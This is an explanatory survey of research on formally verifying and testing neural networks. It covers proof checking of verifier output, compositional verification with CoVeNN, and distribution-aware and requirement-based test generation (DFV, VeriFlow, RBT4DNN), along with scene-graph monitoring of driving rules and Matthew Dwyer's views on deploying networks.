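The evaluation used 16 networks with 25 true robustness properties each, for a total of 400 problems. Working with NeuralSAT, the new checker completed 363 of them (91%) within 1,000 seconds each. The only earlier checker, which works with Marabou, completed 70. On the 200 problems involving convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, the new checker completed 177 and the earlier one completed 1. Part of this gap comes from the verifiers, because the time limit covered both finding and checking the proof.

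The two verifiers also produce different proofs. NeuralSAT's had a median of 36 cases to check, but each case tended to leave hundreds of neurons undecided, which the solver then had to resolve. α,β-CROWN's had a median of 180 cases, which were simpler. A proof with many easy cases may be better to check, because the cases can be split among separate processors.

Accepting such a proof still requires trusting Gurobi, the commercial solver that the checker calls, which is a large program that works with rounded numbers. Running a second solver would reduce that risk. The checker also cannot yet handle residual networks, a common design in which some connections skip layers, though the paper describes this as an engineering gap. Even so, proof checking is the most convincing answer so far to the worry about buggy verifiers, because a fault is much easier to find in 800 lines of code than in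 20,000.

### Verifying a network in pieces

Verifiers often run out of memory on large networks before they run out of time. They do much of their work on graphics processors, which usually have less memory than the rest of the machine. In *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025), Duong and colleagues ran the verifiers NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN on residual networks of increasing depth, using a graphics processor with 24 GB of memory. Both verifiers could handle networks with up to nine blocks of layers but ran out of memory on deeper ones.

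Their tool, CoVeNN, splits a network into consecutive pieces and uses an existing verifier to check one piece at a time. It proves a range for each output of the first piece, then verifies the second piece assuming its inputs stay within those ranges. Together, these proofs establish the property for the whole network.

The proof succeeds only if the ranges are tight enough. In the paper's example, a quick analysis proves that the two outputs of the first piece stay within ±5 and ±10, which is too loose to verify the second piece. CoVeNN then samples the first piece's outputs, which reach only ±2 and ±4, and guesses ranges in between, ±3 and ±5. The verifier cannot prove these ranges, but the attempt establishes ±4 and ±7, which are tight enough to verify the second piece.

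The evaluation covered seven networks with 20 robustness properties each. The table shows how many of the 20 each tool proved. CoVeNN used NeuralSAT as its verifier. The ResNets are residual networks that classify images, and the VAEs compress an input and reconstruct it.

| Network | Layers | Neurons | CoVeNN | NeuralSAT alone | α,β-CROWN alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE, base | 20 | 43,000 | 20 | 3 | 1 |
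| VAE, wide | 20 | 86,000 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| VAE, deep | 28 | 44,000 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| ResNet6 | 20 | 283,000 | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| ResNet12 | 38 | 627,000 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| ResNet18 | 56 | 700,000 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| ResNet36 | 110 | 1,032,000 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 95 | 14 | 11 |

CoVeNN solved nearly seven times as many problems as the better of the two verifiers did alone. Almost all of the gain comes from networks on which the other tools ran out of memory or time. On ResNet6, which NeuralSAT could handle whole, CoVeNN solved no more problems than NeuralSAT did. When it used α,β-CROWN, CoVeNN solved 59 problems, though Duong and colleagues acknowledge that they did not tune α,β-CROWN as its developers would. The NeuralSAT version solved 45 without the step that tightens the ranges. Forty-two of the 140 problems were not solved by any tool.

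Separate ranges also lose information about how the outputs of a piece vary together. Suppose CoVeNN cut the worked example just after its hidden neurons. The ranges would be 0 to 2 for h₁ and 0 to 3 for h₂, which can't be tightened because real inputs reach both ends of each. From those ranges alone, y₁ − y₂ could be as low as −1.5, so CoVeNN would return "unknown". It also returns "unknown" when a property is false, because it does not yet search for counterexamples.

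### The distance to the largest models

ResNet36 has about 706,000 parameters, the numbers set during training. A language model with 500 billion parameters is some 700,000 times larger. Verifiers have handled bigger networks than ResNet36, but sometimes on easier questions. For instance, VNN-COMP includes an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and some of the properties to be checked for it allow only a single pixel to change.

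For transformers, the type of network behind language models, the gap is even wider. The vision transformers in the 2024 competition had about 70,000 parameters because their proposers kept them shallow and narrow. A chatbot safety benchmark in the same competition involves verifying a classifier of about 4,000 parameters. The classifier receives a numerical summary of each sentence from a language model, which the proof does not cover.

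One reply is that many safety-critical networks are small. ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, has 300 neurons per network, and the best tools can settle all 186 of its standard problems. Casadio and colleagues, who proposed the chatbot benchmark, also suggest using a small verified network to screen the inputs to a large unverified one. The case for small controllers is strong, but the case for screening is weaker because the proof covers a box around the paraphrases that the researchers generated, and a new paraphrase with the same meaning can fall outside it.

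### What the properties leave out

All 140 of CoVeNN's properties and all 400 in the proof-checking study concern robustness around a particular input. They require that small changes to that input do not alter the answer or, for the VAEs, that the reconstruction stays close to the original. A network that mistakes a certain stop sign for a speed limit sign can still satisfy such a property if it makes the same mistake on every slightly altered copy.

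The methods apply to more than robustness. DNNV rewrites many other properties as robustness problems, so progress on robustness carries over to them. The competition's benchmarks also include broader requirements. One ACAS Xu rule requires a certain output to stay below a threshold when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. A set of control problems added to the 2025 competition requires safety conditions to hold over every state a controller might face, rather than near a few examples.

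But the inputs in those problems are quantities such as distance and speed, so an engineer can write down the region of inputs that matters. No one can describe a pedestrian in terms of pixels this way, and robustness around a given picture is a popular property for image networks largely because people can state it.

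## Testing neural networks with realistic inputs and written requirements

An engineer who cannot describe a pedestrian in pixels also cannot tell a tool which images are worth checking. There are 256⁷⁸⁴ possible greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, the usual size for handwritten digits, and almost all of them look like random noise. A verifier or test generator that treats all images alike may return one of the noise images as a counterexample. The network's answer may well be absurd, but that image would never occur in use.

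In *Distribution-aware Validation and Verification of Neural Networks*, the abstract of a seminar talk, Dwyer (2021) compared a network's data distribution to a precondition in ordinary software, calling it "an implicit precondition on the use of the network". A precondition is a requirement that a function's caller has to meet. A square root function, for instance, may require a number that is not negative. Testing and verification can concentrate on inputs that meet the network's precondition, while the running system has to deal with the rest. Nobody has written this precondition down, so Dwyer and his colleagues learn an approximation of it from the training data.

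### Separating valid tests from invalid ones

In *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) examined three tools that generate tests for image networks: DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic. These tools alter existing images to provoke mistakes and to activate neurons that earlier tests did not. None of them checks whether the altered image still resembles anything in the training data. The study used eight networks, four for handwritten digits and four for digits in street photographs, all at least 94% accurate.

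To judge the tests, Dola and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder (VAE). Its encoder reduces an image to a short list of numbers, the image's coordinates in a *latent space*, and its decoder turns coordinates back into an image. In the version they used, the decoder also yields a probability for the original image, which tends to be higher for images like the training data. They chose the cut-off probability that best separated real digits from pictures of clothing.

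On average, 42% of the generated tests were invalid by this measure, including every test from DeepConcolic. DeepXplore's share of invalid tests depended heavily on how it altered the image. Over 90% of its handwritten digits were invalid with its "occlusion" setting, which covers part of the picture, but fewer than 1% were invalid with its "blackout" setting.

Invalid tests also distort neuron coverage, a common measure of thoroughness that gives the share of neurons activated by at least one test. In one network with 52 neurons, 100 valid tests from DeepXplore activated 36, and adding 100 invalid ones raised the total to 42. Across all the networks, tools and coverage measures, invalid tests covered at least as much as valid ones 72% of the time. A developer who aims only for higher coverage may therefore end up collecting invalid tests.

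Dola and colleagues then added the probability the VAE assigns to an image to the score that DeepXplore maximises, so that the search favours images that are both troublesome for the network and plausible. The new version produced 5.6 times as many valid tests for handwritten digits and 1.6 times as many for street digits. The average time per valid test fell from 4.7 minutes to 1.7. These figures show that the search works, but not that a person would accept the images, because the same VAE guided the search and determined which results counted as valid.

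### When the model of the data is wrong

The VAE is a learned network and may reject rare but real inputs. It rejected 0.3% of real handwritten digits and 2.4% of real street digits. These rates are low, but the rejected images are probably the unusual ones, on which the network under test is also more likely to fail.

Dola and colleagues repeated the classification with a different generative model, PixelCNN++. The two models agreed about DeepConcolic but not about DLFuzz.

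| Tests | Invalid according to the VAE | Invalid according to PixelCNN++ |
|---|---|---|
| DLFuzz, handwritten digits | 36–46% for three networks, under 1% for the fourth | 100% |
| DLFuzz, street digits | 9–20% | over 60% |
| DeepConcolic, both kinds | 100% | 100% |

So the finding that these tools produce many invalid tests is fairly secure, but the 42% figure depends on the choice of model. The choice of datasets also matters, because generative models sometimes give higher probabilities to images from an unrelated dataset than to images like those they were trained on. Dola and colleagues chose two datasets that were known not to cause this problem, but a team working with medical scans might not be able to do the same.

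They reply in part that better generative models can replace the VAE without changing the rest of the method. Later work also looks for rare inputs deliberately. In 2023 Dola, Dwyer and Soffa published input distribution coverage, which measures how thoroughly a set of tests covers combinations of features in the latent space. The idea comes from combinatorial testing of ordinary software. Suppose the latent space has eight coordinates, each divided into ten intervals. Choosing an interval for every coordinate gives 100 million combinations, far too many to test. But there are only 2,800 ways to pick two coordinates and an interval for each, and every test covers 28 of them, so a few hundred well-chosen tests can cover them all.

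CIT4DNN, which the three published with Rory McDaniel in 2024, uses the same idea to generate diverse and rare tests. A VAE's coordinates usually follow a bell curve centred on zero, and a value beyond 3 in either direction turns up about once in 370 draws. A generator can choose such values deliberately. This responds well to the worry that tests will cluster around typical images, but it does less to answer the original objection, because a kind of input that was missing from the training data may not be represented in the latent space at all.

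### Verifying over realistic inputs

A generative model can also restrict a verifier's search. *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs* (2021), by Toledo, Shriver and colleagues including Dwyer and Elbaum, describes a method called DFV that attaches a learned model to the front of the network under analysis.

If the model is the decoder of a VAE with an eight-dimensional latent space, the combined network takes eight numbers, turns them into an image and classifies the image. The verifier searches over those eight numbers instead of 784 pixels. A counterexample is a point in the latent space, and the decoder turns it into a picture that should look like a digit. Existing verifiers and falsifiers can analyze the combined network without modification, because it is itself a neural network.

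Toledo and colleagues tried DFV with seven tools, two networks and 93 models of the data. The counterexamples were much more representative of the data, but performance varied between tools, models and kinds of image. Some of this variation is to be expected, since the tools must also analyze the decoder's neurons.

A successful proof strictly covers only the decoder's approximations of real images. Eight numbers cannot reproduce every detail of a handwritten digit, so most real digits differ slightly from anything the decoder can produce. To extend the proof to the real images, an engineer would also need to know that the network treats each image and its approximation alike.

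*VeriFlow* (2024), by other researchers, uses a flow model instead. The steps of a flow model can run in reverse, so each image has its own point in the latent space and the gap disappears. Two verifiers completed the paper's tasks on digits within seconds, although one was up to 70 times slower than the other. The boundary between likely and unlikely images still comes from training. According to a 2023 review, *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, distribution-aware testing finds more meaningful faults but cannot provide a deterministic guarantee of safety.

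### From a written requirement to a test

Realistic inputs are of limited use to a tester who doesn't know what the network should do with them. Robustness tests don't require the tester to know the correct output, because they check only that it stays the same after a small change to the input. For a driving network, an engineer would rather start from a rule, for example that the network shall not accelerate if a vehicle is within 10 metres, in front and in the same lane.

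*RBT4DNN* (2025), by Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues including Dola and Dwyer, generates tests from rules of this form. The precondition, which follows "if", describes visible features of the scene, and the postcondition, which follows "shall", restricts the network's output. The postcondition is easy to check because acceleration is a number that the network produces, but finding pictures that satisfy the precondition is hard.

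RBT4DNN first labels every training image with terms from a fixed glossary, such as "within 10 metres" or "in the same lane". A vision-language model labels images of faces and animals by answering a yes-or-no question about each feature, while an existing program labels digits by measuring their thickness, slant and height.

Next, it selects the training images that satisfy the precondition and uses them to adjust Flux, a text-to-image model with 12 billion parameters. Without this step, Flux produced driving scenes in which the camera angle shifted or cars drove the wrong way. The adjustment trains only a small set of added parameters. On one graphics processor, it took 52 to 83 minutes on average, depending on the dataset. Each requirement needs its own adjusted model, since models trained on several requirements at once produced images that matched the preconditions less often.

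Finally, the adjusted model generates new images, the network under test processes them, and a short program checks each output against the postcondition. For the rule above, any positive acceleration is a failure.

Mozumder and colleagues wrote 23 requirements for four kinds of image.

| Images | Requirements | Example | Networks tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 6 | A very thick 7 is still a 7 | One classifier, 99.5% accurate |
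| Faces | 6 | A person wearing eyeglasses and a hat is wearing eyeglasses | One classifier, 90.3% accurate |
| Simulated driving | 7 | If a red or yellow light controls the lane, decelerate | One network for steering and acceleration |
| Animals, from ImageNet | 4 | An animal with feathers, wings, a beak and two legs is some kind of bird | Three classifiers, 85–87% accurate |

The bird requirement is deliberately weak. A network still passes if it confuses two of the 59 bird categories in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Labelling a bird as something other than a bird is a more serious mistake.

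### What the tests found

In the main experiment, on digits, faces and driving, Mozumder and colleagues generated 1,000 images for each requirement and repeated the process ten times. Separately trained classifiers judged that 91.9% of the images satisfied the relevant requirement's precondition. For driving, the figure was 82.3%, but some of the mismatches were mistakes by the classifiers. At least one test failed for 17 of the 19 requirements.

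The reported false positive rates are below 11.5%, measured as a share of all tests, including those that passed. A false positive here is a test that fails although its image does not satisfy the precondition. A developer reading a list of failures would want to know how many of those failures are likely to be false, and that share can be higher than the reported rate.

One driving requirement is that the car accelerate when its light is green and no vehicle is within 10 metres ahead in its lane. The false positive rate was 11.3%, but all 30 failures that several of the authors inspected were false positives. Every image contained a vehicle that was too close, so the network was right not to accelerate. They then removed images with vehicles 16 to 25 metres ahead from the training set, to make near and distant vehicles easier to tell apart, and generated 1,000 new tests. One failed, and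 it was also a false positive. This requirement is among the 17, although it provided no evidence of a fault.

The network very often violated the red-light requirement as written. In the images the researchers inspected, though, the light was so far down the road that a driver might reasonably not be braking yet. They suggested limiting the rule to lights within 25 metres. The tests had found a fault in the requirement, but no clear evidence of one in the network.

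The face results are more convincing evidence of faults in a network. In sampled failures for two of the requirements, the person was plainly wearing glasses and the classifier did not detect them. A comparison with images that passed suggested that gender might be involved in the failures, but samples of five images are too small to establish that.

On ImageNet, the three classifiers passed between 93.7% and 99.5% of the tests. The insect requirement had the lowest pass rate, with an estimated false positive rate of 2.3%. About a third of its failures occurred in all three networks, often because they labeled a flower instead of the insect on it. Either label would be defensible, but these networks could give only one. Other failures occurred in only one network, such as a tendency to label insects as ticks, which have eight legs.

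### Driving rules and scene graphs

For the driving images, RBT4DNN takes its labels from *scene graphs*, which list the objects in a scene and the relations between them. Suppose a graph records that the car with the camera is in lane 1, lane 2 is to the left of lane 1, and car 17 is in lane 2. A program can combine these relations to conclude that car 17 is in the lane to the left. It does not have to interpret paint, curves or shadows, because whatever produced the graph has already done so.

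Scene graphs can also show how varied a set of driving images is. If two photographs show the same arrangement of cars and lanes, the second adds little to a test of how the car handles traffic, even if almost every pixel differs. In 2024, Woodlief, Toledo, Elbaum and Dwyer developed S3C, which uses scene graphs to measure this variety, or coverage.

The same four researchers published a method in 2024 for specifying driving rules over scene graphs and monitoring whether a car obeys them. RBT4DNN's seven driving requirements come from rules in that work, which the researchers based on Virginia's driving code. In temporal logic, the rule about the vehicle ahead becomes:

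□((within 10 m ∧ in front ∧ same lane) → ¬accelerate)

At each moment, the monitor searches the scene graph for a vehicle that meets all three conditions. If it finds one, it checks whether the car is accelerating. To check a rule about order, the monitor uses a series of scene graphs. For example, "Do not enter the junction before stopping at the stop sign" follows the precedence pattern from Dwyer's 1999 catalogue, but the monitor reads the events from scene graphs instead of a program's variables. In 2025 the group published Scene Flow Specifications, for richer rules about how a scene changes over time.

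The rule about the vehicle ahead comes from a Virginia law against following too closely. Mozumder and colleagues made the rule's precondition stricter than the law and its postcondition weaker, so that anything that violates the rule should also violate the law. This works at 50 km/h, where the shortest gap that the state's guidance recommends, two seconds, is about 28 metres. Below 18 km/h, however, a two-second gap is less than 10 metres, so a car moving off in a queue of traffic could break the rule while driving properly. The rule probably also needs a condition on speed.

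A monitor also depends on the accuracy of its graph. In a simulator, the graph can come from the simulator's own record of where everything is, but a real car has to construct it from sensor data, usually with another neural network. If that network fails to detect the vehicle ahead, the monitor will miss the violation too. The driving images for RBT4DNN all came from one town in CARLA, a driving simulator. The group released a scene graph generator for CARLA in 2025.

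Other researchers are now working on similar problems. *Abstract Scene Graphs* (2025) presents a formal way to state and monitor spatial rules for automated driving, and cites both the 2024 monitoring method and Scene Flow Specifications. *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets* (2026) applies scene graphs to data recorded from the car's own viewpoint, and cites the CARLA generator. Under their Army Research Office grant, Dwyer and Elbaum also aim to train networks to obey such rules, so that a monitor has fewer violations to catch.

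### Dwyer's views on deployment

Dwyer's public statements about neural networks are mostly technical. He treats a network as a software component whose use in a system must be justified by more than high accuracy. In *RBT4DNN*, he and his co-authors argue that although a driving network for Virginia would undoubtedly be trained on data relevant to the state's traffic laws, this alone gives no evidence that it will obey them in new situations. They point out that developers of aircraft and medical devices must be able to trace each test to the requirement it supports, and they want the same for learned components.

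He also wants to protect networks from inputs outside the distribution. The 2021 paper with Dola and Soffa ends with a sketch of a "defensive" network, in which a detector first examines each input and returns an error if it looks unfamiliar. Testers would then check the network on valid inputs and the detector on a much wider range. This would make the precondition explicit and partly answer the objection about rare inputs, because the system would at least detect them. Whether that helps depends on what the system can do after an error. A program that sorts post can pass an unfamiliar envelope to a person, but a car at speed needs a safe way to continue or stop, which the sketch does not provide.

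In these papers and the seminar abstract, Dwyer takes no position on catastrophic risk, AI alignment or regulation.

He and his co-authors acknowledge that when RBT4DNN finds no failures, a developer cannot yet tell whether the network is sound or the tests were too similar. They propose using CIT4DNN's systematic coverage of latent space so that developers could also measure how much of the precondition the tests had explored.
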